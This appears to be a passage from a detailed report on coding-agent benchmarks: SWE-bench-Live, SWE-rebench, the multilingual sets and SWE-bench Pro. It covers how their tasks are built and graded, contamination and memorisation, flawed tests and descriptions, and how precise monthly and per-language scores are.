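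Finally, the pipeline runs the tests with and without the reference patch, as SWE-bench does. It repeats these runs several times and discards tasks with inconsistent results, because a test that fails at random could reject a good patch. These runs cover the project's test suite, not just the edited test files. The median task has 1,865 pass-to-pass tests, compared with 51 in SWE-bench, so the grader is more likely to detect when a patch breaks a distant part of the program.

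The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. The largest contributor, the package manager Conan, supplied 10% of them, far less than Django's share of Verified. Zhang and colleagues call the pipeline fully automated. But according to *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025), whose team extended RepoLaunch, people originally did two steps by hand, extracting the final install and test commands from the agent's history and validating the reference patch.

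### How SWE-rebench builds and runs its tasks

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) comes from Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI. The team started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 permissively licensed Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a single issue, changed both tests and other code, and touched no more than 15 files. This left about 153,400 candidates.

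RepoLaunch explores each project interactively, but Badertdinov and colleagues chose a cheaper method. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the project's set-up files and writes up to three install recipes, each listing the Python version, the required packages and the commands for installing and testing the project. A script follows each recipe, and if a recipe fails, the model uses the error log to revise it. Tasks from the same minor version of a project share a recipe. In a trial on 18 SWE-bench tasks, three recipes per task got eight tasks running. An interactive agent got the same number running but cost much more.

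The recipes worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. After running the tests with and without the reference patch, the team had 21,336 valid tasks, about 14% of the candidates, from 3,468 projects. This selection favours projects that a language model can install from their documentation and that use standard test tools. The program that reads test results can fail on projects with heavily customised testing, such as Django. To keep the valid tasks working, the team records the exact version of every package after the first successful installation.

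There were too many tasks to review by hand, so the team trained Qwen on the human ratings collected when screening tasks for SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the model predicts how clear the issue is, how hard the task is, and whether the tests depend too much on implementation details.

The first leaderboard used 294 of the tasks, from 169 projects, all with issues from 2025. It excluded tasks whose reference patch changed more than three files or was longer than 500 words, and tasks that the model had labelled as very hard. Large changes are therefore missing, as they mostly are from SWE-bench Verified.

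Labs usually test their own models on SWE-bench, and each lab uses its own scaffold. Badertdinov and colleagues run every model themselves with the same simple scaffold and prompts. Every model can work with at most 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once. Each model attempts every task five times. The leaderboard shows the average resolve rate and pass@5, the share of tasks the model solved at least once in five attempts.

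It also marks a result as potentially contaminated if any of the issues was created before the model's release. This rule is cautious, because the training cutoff comes before the release, often by months. GPT-5.4, for example, has a version date of 5 March 2026, so the rule applies to its results on tasks from February, even though OpenAI had probably stopped collecting training data before then.

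### The gap between old and new tasks in 2025

Two teams found in 2025 that agents did much worse on their new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, with the same settings on Verified and SWE-bench-Live. It solved 43.20% of the Verified tasks and 19.25% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven open-weight models on Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025.

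| Model | Verified | SWE-rebench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Both teams suggested that models might have memorised or overfitted to the older benchmark. But the tasks also differ in quality, because neither new benchmark had been through a human screening like the one behind Verified. GPT-4o scored only about half as high on the unscreened original as on Verified, although both draw on the same projects and years, so a score can halve even when the tasks are no newer. The seven models in the table kept between 54% and 82% of their Verified scores, a smaller relative loss than GPT-4o's. The SWE-rebench team also warns on its website that scores may look lower than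 on Verified because nobody has checked that every task is solvable.

The new tasks in SWE-bench-Live also require larger changes. The median fix changes 24 lines in two files, while in Verified the median is seven lines and most fixes stay within one file. The agent that scored 19.25% solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in a single file, about as well as it did on Verified. It solved fewer than 10% of the tasks whose fix changed more than 100 lines, and none whose fix touched seven or more files.

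The issue dates are more evidence against the memorisation explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and most SWE-bench-Live tasks are from 2024, so many were not new to the model even though they were newer than SWE-bench. If having seen a fix in training helped much, the agent should have scored highest on the oldest issues, but its score stayed roughly level from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, with a small dip at the end of 2024. This doesn't rule out memorisation of Verified, because training data may include an ordinary fix from 2024 once and a well-known benchmark task many times.

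Zhang and colleagues found some support for overfitting when they divided their results by project. The agent solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the rest, even though the SWE-bench projects are about three times as large on average. But with so few tasks, chance alone could produce a difference of up to six points. Even on the SWE-bench projects, the agent's score was barely half its score on Verified, so familiarity with the projects explains little of the gap between the two benchmarks.

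Comparing the two DeepSeek models holds task difficulty constant. The newer version scored 4.5 points higher than the older one on Verified but no better on the tasks from March and April. This would be expected if the newer model had seen more of Verified or similar material. However, it also gained 2.6 points on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025, which makes this explanation less convincing.

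GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points lower on newer SWE-rebench tasks than on Verified. When Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in Verified, the gap shrank by 11.2 points, which gives a rough idea of how much of it comes from familiarity. Much of the rest probably comes from harder tasks and worse tests, though the model may still have recognised some fixes despite the disguise.

Memorisation may have become more important since then. In September 2026, Vals AI, a company that runs its own benchmark tests, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on Verified. OpenAI's audit had found 82 of the 500 tasks extremely hard or impossible to pass fairly. If the run covered the full set, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of those 82. Either the auditors were too harsh or the model knew details that the descriptions leave out. A model could only guess such details for an issue created after its training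 cutoff.

### Tests and descriptions that nobody revises

New issues still come with tests that a developer wrote to check one particular patch, so the tests can be as strict or incomplete as those in SWE-bench. The quality labels in SWE-rebench are too inaccurate to find most of the bad tests. Badertdinov and colleagues checked the labels against human ratings of 413 examples. Accuracy alone is a misleading measure here, because a model that always predicted the more common rating would also often be right.

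| Label | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner rating | Share of high ratings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test correctness | 67% | 56% | 42% |
| Issue clarity | 79% | 80% | 20% |
| Difficulty | 81% | 76% | 71% |

On the scale from the Verified screening, higher ratings mean worse tests, vaguer issues or harder tasks. The model failed to flag more than half of the bad tests and four fifths of the unclear issues. Its clarity labels were slightly less accurate than labeling every issue clear would have been. The filters for the first leaderboard use only the difficulty label. The full dataset also includes the test and clarity labels, so users can do their own filtering.

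Badertdinov and colleagues print one of these tasks in full, from a small project called typedflow. The issue reports that a new syntax "doesn't work" and mentions a problem with how long cached data lasts. The hidden test requires an internal value, `cache_table.life`, to equal 1. The model gave the description the worst possible rating for clarity. The task is too old for the leaderboard because it dates from 2019, but the filters would not reject a 2025 issue for being equally vague.

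The SWE-rebench leaderboard filters out tasks with one kind of overly strict test. Like SWE-bench, it drops tasks whose tests hit import or attribute errors before the fix. SWE-bench could miss some of these errors because it ran some projects' tests with shortened error messages. SWE-rebench keeps enough of the messages to detect them.

The filter also removes larger tasks that would be fair if the agent knew the names of the functions that the tests call. In February 2026, the team therefore began adding these names, along with the functions' signatures and descriptions, according to the SWE-rebench leaderboard page (2026). With this information, an agent could have passed the pylint task that required a function called `get_annotation`, but it would not have helped with the scikit-learn task, where the test requires a particular warning message.

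New issues can also contain the solution. Badertdinov and colleagues show GPT-4.1 working on a task from scikit-rf, a library for radio engineering. The user who reported the bug had included two faulty lines that test `x`, followed by corrected lines that test `y`. GPT-4.1 found the function, made the same correction and submitted it. None of the filters checks for a fix in the issue text.

In July 2025, SWE-bench-Live's developers also used a language model to filter the full dataset into a smaller one, according to an earlier version of the benchmark's README (2025). The accuracy of such a filter matters as much as the age of the tasks, and the SWE-rebench labels show how hard it is to judge tests automatically.

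### How precise a monthly score is

Adding only recent tasks also keeps each batch small. SWE-rebench's February 2026 leaderboard has 57 tasks from 46 projects. Its top six entries include Junie, a coding agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Entry | Resolve rate | Standard error between runs | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 0.66 | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 64.4% | 1.85 | 73.7% |
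| GLM-5 | 62.8% | 0.86 | 70.2% |
| Junie | 62.8% | 1.02 | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 62.8% | 1.79 | 70.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 62.7% | 0.74 | 71.9% |

The small standard errors in the table measure only how much a score varies when the model repeats the same 57 tasks, not how much it might differ on another 57. Treating each task as a single independent trial gives a rough estimate of that difference. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Opus 4.6, that is √(0.653 × 0.347 / 57), or 6.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points, in each direction, from 53% to 78%.

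The top six entries are within 2.6 points of each other, the equivalent of one and a half tasks. Running each model five times barely narrows the interval, because most outcomes are the same every time. Opus 4.6 solved 34 tasks in all five runs and 17 in none, which leaves six tasks where the results varied between runs.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this, because all models face the same tasks, so an unusually hard batch lowers every score. But a lead of one or two tasks is too small to show which model is better. The ranking also depends on the measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks seventh by resolve rate (62.3%) but has the highest pass@5 (75.4%).

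Combining several months of tasks would narrow the interval, but it would bring back contamination. At 57 tasks a month, it would take almost nine months to collect as many tasks as Verified has and reduce the interval to about 4 points either way. By then, many of the tasks would be older than the newest models.

### How results age and difficulty drifts

The Lite set of Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live* contains 300 issues from October 2024 to March 2025. In September 2025, the team announced that it would keep this set and another called "verified" frozen so that leaderboard scores remained comparable and testing stayed affordable. Three months later, the team added results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and warned in the README that Claude might have seen the answers because its knowledge extends to July 2025. Models with later cutoffs have the same problem on the frozen sets, even if the full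 dataset keeps growing.

Tasks can also stop working as they age. After complaints from users, Microsoft advised anyone running the benchmark to test the reference patch three times first and drop the tasks where it fails. Researchers may then report the share of the remaining tasks that an agent solves. This makes the scores fairer to the agents but harder to compare, because different tasks may work on different labs' machines.

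SWE-rebench avoids some of these problems by ranking models on recent tasks, but the difficulty of those tasks changes from month to month. The news site AI-Radar (2026) and SWE-rebench's own notes give scores on 48 tasks from January 2026 for several models that also appear on the February leaderboard.

| Model | January 2026 | February 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
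| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

The headline scores rose by 14 points in a month, but the models were the same, so the increase must come from easier tasks, changes in the method, or both. The SWE-rebench team added function names to some tasks in February. It also removed the worked example from the prompt and dropped its limit of 80 steps per task.

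It is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, doesn't use SWE-rebench's scaffold, so the new prompt and step limit did not affect it. Its score rose by only 5.5 points, from 52.9% to 58.4%, which suggests that the scaffold changes account for part of the larger increases. But when the team doubled the step limit for GPT-5 at high effort in September 2025, the model's score rose by only two points, from 36.3% to 38.3%. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 57.6% in December to 52.5% in February despite the looser rules, perhaps because December's tasks suited it better.

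The "fixed" scaffold has changed in other ways too. In September 2025, the team tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets the model keep its reasoning from earlier steps. They left the result off the leaderboard because other reasoning models did not yet have this option. Two months later, they adopted the mode for all OpenAI models. Using one scaffold makes models comparable within a month, but a change like this can shift scores from one month to the next.

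The safest way to measure progress is therefore to compare old and new models on the same batch. This is often possible only for a short time on SWE-rebench, which stops testing older models to make room for new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 led the October 2025 leaderboard but has no score for February 2026. Comparing it with the February models would require linking the two months through models that appear in several batches, and each link adds sampling error.

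### Whether the monthly updates continued

Zhang and colleagues planned to update SWE-bench-Live every month. The first update, in June 2025, brought it to 1,565 tasks from 164 projects, according to the project website (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). In September, the team added issues up to August and promised 50 new Python tasks every month.

The public record of Python updates stops there. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the README's news list includes only new test results in December, an edition for other programming languages in January and one for Windows in March. In March, the SWE-bench-Live page on the dataset site Hugging Face still advertised "continuous monthly updates", but its recent activity was on the two new editions. The team may have added Python tasks without announcing them, so the dates of the issues are a better guide to how recent the tasks are than the announcements.

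SWE-rebench kept to its schedule for longer. Its leaderboard has notes for every month from August 2025 to February 2026. The benchmark then switched to larger, less frequent batches, beginning with 110 Python tasks from March, April and part of May 2026, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026). The larger batch reduces the sampling error from 12 points to about 9 for a model that solves about 65% of the tasks. But the oldest tasks in a batch are more than two months old when the results come out, which leaves more time for them to enter new models' training data.

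By June 2026, the collection had grown to 860 Python tasks. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) describes them as monthly sets that the team continuously adds to, so researchers can choose tasks newer than a given model's cutoff. In July, the team extended the benchmark to Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript. GLM-5.2 scored 62.9% in that update, the highest of the open-weight models, according to Daily News' *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks*.

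## Benchmarks in more programming languages

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench collected newer issues, but both started with Python alone, as SWE-bench had. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) reviewed 242 studies and found that the early benchmarks mostly test bug fixes in Python libraries, frameworks and developer tools. An agent that does well on these may do worse in Java or C++, because training data contains different amounts of code in each language and many scaffolds rely on Python tools.

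Rashid, Bock and colleagues (2025) adapted three open-source scaffolds to Java, JavaScript and TypeScript for *SWE-PolyBench*, and found that they relied on Python. One of them, Agentless, used Python's code parser to find the functions to change and ran Python scripts to reproduce bugs. The team gave it a parser that handles many languages. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the adapted version still edited only 29.5% of the files that needed changes in Java tasks, compared with 60.9% in Python. SWE-agent reached 51.6% in Java with the same model, so much of the difficulty came from Agentless itself.

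The other two scaffolds needed changes too. Aider normally runs a project's existing tests to check for new errors, but it could read results only from pytest, so the team removed that step. SWE-agent needed Python 3.11 inside every test environment, including those for Java and JavaScript. It could not run in 129 of them, and 18 of the tasks in those environments counted as failures because the team never got a SWE-agent patch for them.

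### What changes outside Python

Python runs source code directly, so an edit takes effect the next time the tests start. C++, Rust or Java code has to be compiled first. If a grader applied an agent's patch to a C++ project and ran the tests without recompiling, it would test the old program. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a set-up agent add a rebuild command that runs between the patch and the tests.

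Compilation also changes how tests fail. In Python, a test that calls a missing function usually fails without affecting other test files. In a compiled language, the same call can stop the whole test program from building, so no tests run. Pipelines that compare test results before and after the fix then have no earlier results to use, and many discard the task as broken.

Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) keep such tasks in *SWE-Bench++*, which is unrelated to SWE-Bench+, the earlier audit of SWE-agent's patches. They run the tests on three versions of each project: the original code, the original code with the new tests, and the code after the full pull request. If the second version doesn't build because the tests need code that the pull request adds, they treat the task as a feature request and use the new tests that pass in the third version as its fail-to-pass tests. In a sample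 of 488 tasks, 38.5% were feature requests, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench.

Build tools also vary more outside Python. Java projects typically use Maven or Gradle, and older ones may need an older Java release, so SWE-rebench V2 has separate base images for Java 11, 17 and 21. For the original Python benchmark, SWE-rebench found that fixed install recipes worked as often as an agent that explored each project, but across ten languages the agent did better. On 103 projects, the fixed procedure reproduced a known working set-up 12.1% of the time on the first try. An interactive agent with the same model succeeded up to 27.1% of the time on the first try, and 62.7% when given ten tries.

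The grader also has to parse the test results. Most Python projects use pytest, but C and C++ projects use several test programs with different output formats, and Scala projects can print test names in a different order on each run. Badertdinov and colleagues ask for structured XML reports where a project supports them. For other projects, they use a language model to write a parser for the logs.

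A faulty parser can fail correct patches or pass wrong ones, as the parsing errors in SWE-bench Verified showed. Wang, Ramalho and colleagues check each generated parser by breaking a test and seeing whether the parser reports the failure. About 16% of their tasks were usable only because of generated parsers, and most of these came from projects with unusual test output.

Each language has its own package manager, and downloading packages again for each test would be slow and unreliable. Benchmark developers therefore store the packages in the task's Docker image, which also lets the tests run without a network connection. The images for SWE-rebench V2 take up 26 tebibytes, and building images to validate its candidates took about 26,400 machine-hours.

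### Benchmarks that people assembled

The first large extensions relied on people to set up projects and select tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) initially had 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. The project employed 68 expert annotators. Two people labelled each task and others reviewed the labels, much as OpenAI's reviewers had done for SWE-bench Verified. The conference version adds 500 Python tasks, for a total of 2,132.

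Kabir Khandpur's *SWE-bench Multilingual* (2025) is smaller and cheaper to run, with 300 tasks in nine languages: C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. The tasks come from 42 projects according to the post's text, but its table lists 41. Khandpur started from the most starred projects in each language. About 30% of those selected wouldn't build locally or took too long to build or test, so he dropped them.

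Khandpur then read the issues and rejected vague ones, as well as pull requests that fixed several issues at once or took a different approach from the one in the issue. Khandpur also rejected tasks whose tests would fail valid solutions, for example by requiring a particular error message. This screening should remove many overly strict tests, but it depends on one developer rather than three independent reviewers per task.

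SWE-PolyBench has 2,110 tasks from 21 projects, none of which appear in SWE-bench. Of these tasks, 1,017 are in JavaScript, 729 in TypeScript, 199 in Python and 165 in Java. A balanced subset has 125 tasks in each language. Rashid and colleagues wrote the environment files by hand but did not have people rate the tests. They excluded pull requests whose tests check the contents of newly created files, since an agent might reasonably give such a file another name.

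### Benchmarks that models assembled

SWE-Bench++ is far larger, with 11,133 tasks in 11 languages from 3,971 projects. A language model sets up each task's environment by filling in a template for the programming language, then uses any build errors to correct it. The pipeline builds each environment three times, runs the reference patch's tests three times, and rejects tasks with inconsistent results. A model also judges whether each task's description matches its tests.

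In the last check, a program inspects strong models' failed attempts and removes tasks where the environment or the description was at fault. This can find tests that reject correct solutions. Like OpenAI's audit of Verified, however, it does not examine attempts that passed, so it can miss tests that accept wrong solutions.

The team started with 137,048 pull requests, of which 8.1% became tasks. The pipeline produced a working environment with readable test results for 41% of the Python candidates, but for only 11% of those in C++ and 10% in C#. These losses depend heavily on the method. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how SWE-bench-Live's set-up agent was extended to other languages, where it built 92% of the C# projects it attempted and 82% of those in C and C++. The two papers' rates are not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues had already removed unclear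 issues and count reading the test results as a separate step.

SWE-bench-Live has two new editions made with the agent. The MultiLang edition has 1,077 tasks from 431 projects in C/C++, C#, Java, Go, JavaScript/TypeScript and Rust. Earlier in 2026, the SWE-bench-Live page on Hugging Face listed 413 tasks for this edition. Its newest pull requests are from July and August 2026, so it kept growing after the announced updates to the Python edition stopped. In every language except Python, a language model rejected more than half of the candidate issues as unreliable.

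For the Windows edition, Li and colleagues sampled 600 Windows-specific issues dated from January 2025 to May 2026. The set-up agent gets up to 90 steps per project on Windows and 60 on Linux. The team used three scaffolds for its other tests, SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code, but none of them supports Windows containers. The team therefore wrote a simple agent for the Windows edition, so the Windows scores also reflect a different scaffold.

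SWE-rebench V2 has 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, but Badertdinov and colleagues intend it mainly for training models, unlike the multilingual leaderboard of July 2026. Three language models read every issue, and any one can reject it as underspecified. When tested against human ratings from the screening for SWE-bench Verified, one model with the chosen prompt found only 10% of the underspecified issues, though 83% of its rejections were correct. Three models together should find more, but many underspecified tasks probably remain.

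### Results by language

The following scores, all for Claude models, are now mainly of historical interest. SWE-PolyBench used the Aider scaffold. In the SWE-Bench++ column, a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts passed, so the scores are higher than single-attempt scores would be.

| Language | SWE-bench Multilingual (3.7 Sonnet) | SWE-PolyBench (3.5 Sonnet) | SWE-Bench++ (Sonnet 4.5) | SWE-rebench V2 sample (Opus 4.5) |
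|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | – | 24.1% | 34.3% | 36.1% |
| Java | 53.5% | 15.8% | 39.8% | – |
| JavaScript | 34.9% (with TypeScript) | 12.6% | 34.7% (with TypeScript) | 26.7% |
| TypeScript | – | 13.0% | – | – |
| Go | 31.0% | – | 28.0% | 15.0% |
| Rust | 58.1% | – | 22.9% | 28.9% |
| C and C++ | 28.6% | – | 57.3% | – |
| PHP | 48.8% | – | 42.9% | – |
| Ruby | 43.2% | – | 53.0% | – |
| C# | – | – | 55.0% | – |
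| Scala | – | – | – | 19.4% |

The ranking of languages changes from one benchmark to the next. Rust scores highest on SWE-bench Multilingual and lowest on SWE-Bench++, while C and C++ rank higher on SWE-Bench++ than on SWE-bench Multilingual. Go scores low in all three columns where it appears, but agents did relatively well in Go on SWE-bench Pro. A low score in a language may reflect the benchmark's choice of projects and tests rather than a model's weakness in that language.

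The size of the required change doesn't explain the differences either. In SWE-PolyBench, a Java fix changes an average of 9.8 functions and classes and a TypeScript fix changes 2.1, yet Aider solved more of the Java tasks. Rust fixes in SWE-bench Multilingual were longer than average, but Rust had the highest resolve rate.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of SWE-bench Multilingual and 63% of Verified, which Khandpur took as a sign that models are better at Python than at other languages. But Verified is older and much better known, so memorisation could also explain the gap. SWE-PolyBench provides stronger evidence, because its Python tasks come from the same pipeline as its other tasks and from projects outside SWE-bench. All three scaffolds did best in Python on that benchmark. In the SWE-rebench V2 sample, however, GPT-5.2 solved fewer of the Python tasks (20.6%) than of the Rust (21.7%)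 or JavaScript (24.4%) tasks.

Scores still differed widely between benchmarks in 2026. In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B on Verified and on the Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench. It solved 374 of 500 tasks (74.8%) on Verified and 41 of 128 (32.0%) on the Java set. The Java score was still the fourth highest of 42 submissions, so the Java set is hard for most agents that have attempted it. Bahrami and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the Java test set-up.

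The newest models also do well in much rarer languages. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) tested them in November on 202 tasks in 13 languages, including Haskell, Erlang and OCaml. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.5% on average over three attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 78.4%, while the small open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B solved 16.7%. The team had removed most of the tasks that another small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, solved every time, so the leading models would probably score higher without this filter. But the team also repaired the tests and descriptions, so these scores are hard to compare with those on other benchmarks.

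### Twelve tasks in C++

Splitting a benchmark by language leaves few tasks per language. Only 12 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual are in C++, according to SWE-bench's leaderboard page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved four of them (33.3%), and solving one more would have raised its score to 41.7%. The rough formula used above for SWE-rebench's monthly scores gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 60% for the 33.3% score.

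Eleven of the 12 C++ tasks also come from one text-formatting library, fmt, so the C++ score mostly measures how well an agent can fix fmt. It is weak evidence of how well the agent would do on game engines, databases or browsers.

The other languages have between 30 and 44 tasks each, counting JavaScript and TypeScript together. For a language with 43 tasks, the interval is about 15 points either way. The 27-point gap between Rust and Go is larger than chance would normally produce for two languages chosen in advance, but these two have the highest and lowest scores of the individual languages apart from C and C++. Claude also solved just two of the 14 Go tasks from the web server Caddy. Without those 14 tasks, its Go score would rise from 31% to 39%.

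Larger benchmarks don't always avoid the problem. The published test of SWE-Bench++ used 1,782 tasks, with roughly 100 to 280 in each language, according to Wang, Ramalho and colleagues. But all nine models' PHP scores are multiples of 1/14, as if there were only 14 PHP tasks, and all their Rust scores are multiples of 1/35. GPT-4o's overall score of 16.9% is also too high to match its scores in individual languages. It scored 28.6% in PHP and at most 13% in any other language, so even 280 PHP tasks could not raise its average to 16.9%. At least some of these figures must be wrong, which is another reason not to rely much on the language rankings.

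Longtail-SWE has between 12 and 27 tasks per language, so a single task can change a language's score by up to 8.3 points. Its overall scores are much more reliable than its scores for individual languages. SWE-PolyBench has 165 Java tasks, which reduces the margin of error for Java to about 6 points at the low scores of 2025 and at most 8 points at any score.

### The flaws that remain

Adding languages reduces dependence on a few projects. No project supplies more than 17 of the 300 tasks (6%) in SWE-bench Multilingual, while Django supplies 46% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Within one language, a single project can still supply a large share of the tasks, as fmt does in C++. The web library Preact supplies 17 of the 43 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks.

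The automatically built sets also include larger changes. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines in three files. In SWE-bench Multilingual the median is 10 lines, close to the seven in Verified. Khandpur explains that choosing clear issues with unambiguous tests favours small fixes, so careful selection can make tasks clearer but still leave them too small.

Using other programming languages does little to prevent contamination. Redis, Terraform and three.js are as public as Django, and developers have discussed them for years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, grouped by task date, show no clear sign of memorisation. It solved 42% of the tasks from 2021 or earlier, 36% of those from 2023 and 44% of those from 2025. But only 16 tasks are from 2025, and all the tasks have had more time to enter the training data of newer models. SWE-Bench++ and the MultiLang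 edition protect better against contamination because users can select tasks by date.

Overly strict tests can be a bigger problem in compiled languages. If a hidden test calls a function that the issue never names, and the agent chooses another name, every test may fail to compile. SWE-Bench++ adds the missing names and signatures to the description as hints rather than filtering out all such tasks, and SWE-rebench V2 supplies similar information. According to its README, Multi-SWE-bench added hints to every task in September 2025. However, hints give away part of the design.

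Badertdinov and colleagues measured how much such flaws affect solve rates. They compared tasks that a model had labelled as clean with tasks it had flagged for problems such as unstated names or reliance on external web pages, matching the two groups by language and size. With three attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% of the clean tasks and 8% of the flagged ones, while GLM-4.7 solved 34% and 6%. Models will therefore score lower in a language with more flagged tasks than in another language they know equally well.

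Tests can also be too weak. Only three of the 41 projects in SWE-bench Multilingual have a higher median number of pass-to-pass tests than SWE-bench's 51. For 10 projects the median is four or fewer, and for Caddy it is zero, so a patch for a typical Caddy task could break existing features and still pass. Some counts may be low because a test program reports a whole file as one test. Wang, Ramalho and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in SWE-Bench++, where patches that a human reviewer would reject can pass sparse developer tests.

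Audits of the multilingual sets appear scarce, and no set seems to have had a public review like OpenAI's audit of Verified. Rashid and colleagues found that agents solved fewer than 10% of the SWE-PolyBench tasks that change three or more files. Without human ratings of the tests, they could not tell how much of the low solve rate came from the difficulty of the tasks and how much from overly specific tests.

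Longtail-SWE comes closest to such an audit. An agent attempted each task, and a second model judged whether any failure was caused by the agent or by a flaw in the task. A third model then rewrote faulty tests or added clarifications, and the cycle repeated until three judge models accepted the task. Tasks went through an average of 4.2 rounds of repair.

Dobrovolskii and colleagues then re-examined 237 accepted tasks using 5,688 attempts by eight models. They fixed errors in how the grader applied patches and read test output, repaired more tests and descriptions, and still had to discard 35 tasks (15%). They had deliberately kept candidates with repairable faults, so other benchmarks may have started with fewer bad tasks. But all 35 had passed three model judges, a stricter automatic check than most of the multilingual sets have had.

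## Task descriptions and tests in SWE-bench Pro, and the audits of them

Deng and Da tried to prevent unfair failures when they built SWE-bench Pro, whereas the developers of Longtail-SWE repaired unfair tasks after agents had failed them. A project's own tests often check for names or messages that nobody could guess from an issue, so people wrote these details into SWE-bench Pro's task descriptions. The team also left out tasks that need only tiny edits, which make up much of SWE-bench Verified. Audits in 2026 nevertheless found faults in 27% to 35% of the public tasks, mostly mismatches between the descriptions and the tests.

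### From two commits to a task

A SWE-bench task starts from a pull request that resolves a reported issue. Deng and Da instead searched each project's history for two consecutive commits (saved versions of the code) where the later one fixes a problem or adds a feature. The agent gets the earlier version. As in SWE-bench, the hidden tests and the reference patch come from the changes between the two versions.

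This method can use changes that nobody reported as an issue, but then someone has to write the task description. Commit messages are often incomplete or missing. One message reads only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". From this, a writer produced a full bug report about an application that cannot import contacts in a newer file format. The report includes steps to reproduce the failure, its effect on users, and a list of the fields the importer should recognise.

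A task description has up to three parts. The problem statement explains what is wrong or missing, in the same format as the project's issues. The requirements list behaviour that the tests check, including the exact wording of a log message if a test checks for it. The interface gives the names, file locations, inputs and outputs of any public functions and classes that the solution must create or change. Without the interface, an agent could write a working feature and still fail because the tests call a function by another name, as in the pylint task that required `get_annotation`.

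Software engineers set up the test environments by hand. The team ran the tests on each reference patch several times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results. People then read every fail-to-pass test, deleted those that were too broad or unrelated to the description, and dropped any task left with no tests. They did not rewrite any tests, so a fair verdict depends on the description covering every detail that the remaining tests check.

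To exclude trivial edits, Deng and Da required at least ten changed lines. The average is 107, but the typical task is probably smaller. Deng and Da say only that "over 100" tasks change more than 100 lines, which suggests that some very large changes pull up the average. In the public set, only about 20 to 30 tasks change more than 500 lines, and about 20 to 30 change ten or more files. Deng and Da also say that they kept only changes to several files, but their results include tasks that change just one.

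### The Open Library task

Deng and Da print one task in full. It comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every published book. Its BookWorm component looks up book details on Amazon and in the ISBNdb database. When those sources have poor data, the book's record stays incomplete or fails to import. According to the problem statement, BookWorm should fall back on Google Books when the Amazon lookup fails or when the only identifier is a 13-digit ISBN, and should return nothing if Google finds no match or more than one.

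A developer could start work from this, but would have to make many choices that the problem statement leaves open. Eight requirements settle some of them. For example:

- A list of accepted sources in a particular file must include the exact text `google_books`.
- The server may turn to Google only if the request sets both `high_priority` and `stage_import` to true.
- If Google returns more than one book, the program must log a warning and store nothing.
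- The stored record must have ten named fields, such as the title and number of pages, in Open Library's own format.

The interface then lists four functions and two classes, each class with one method. One function fetches data from Google, another converts it into an Open Library record, and a third saves the record for import. The interface also specifies which file each one belongs in and what it returns. For instance, `fetch_google_book` must return Google's raw data if the request succeeds and `None` otherwise.

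With these details, the agent has a fair chance of passing tests that call the functions by name, but it no longer has to decide how to divide the feature into functions or where to put them. One of the listed classes, `BaseLookupWorker`, is a general helper for background lookups that isn't mentioned in the problem statement. Few agents would create a class with that name if the interface didn't list it.

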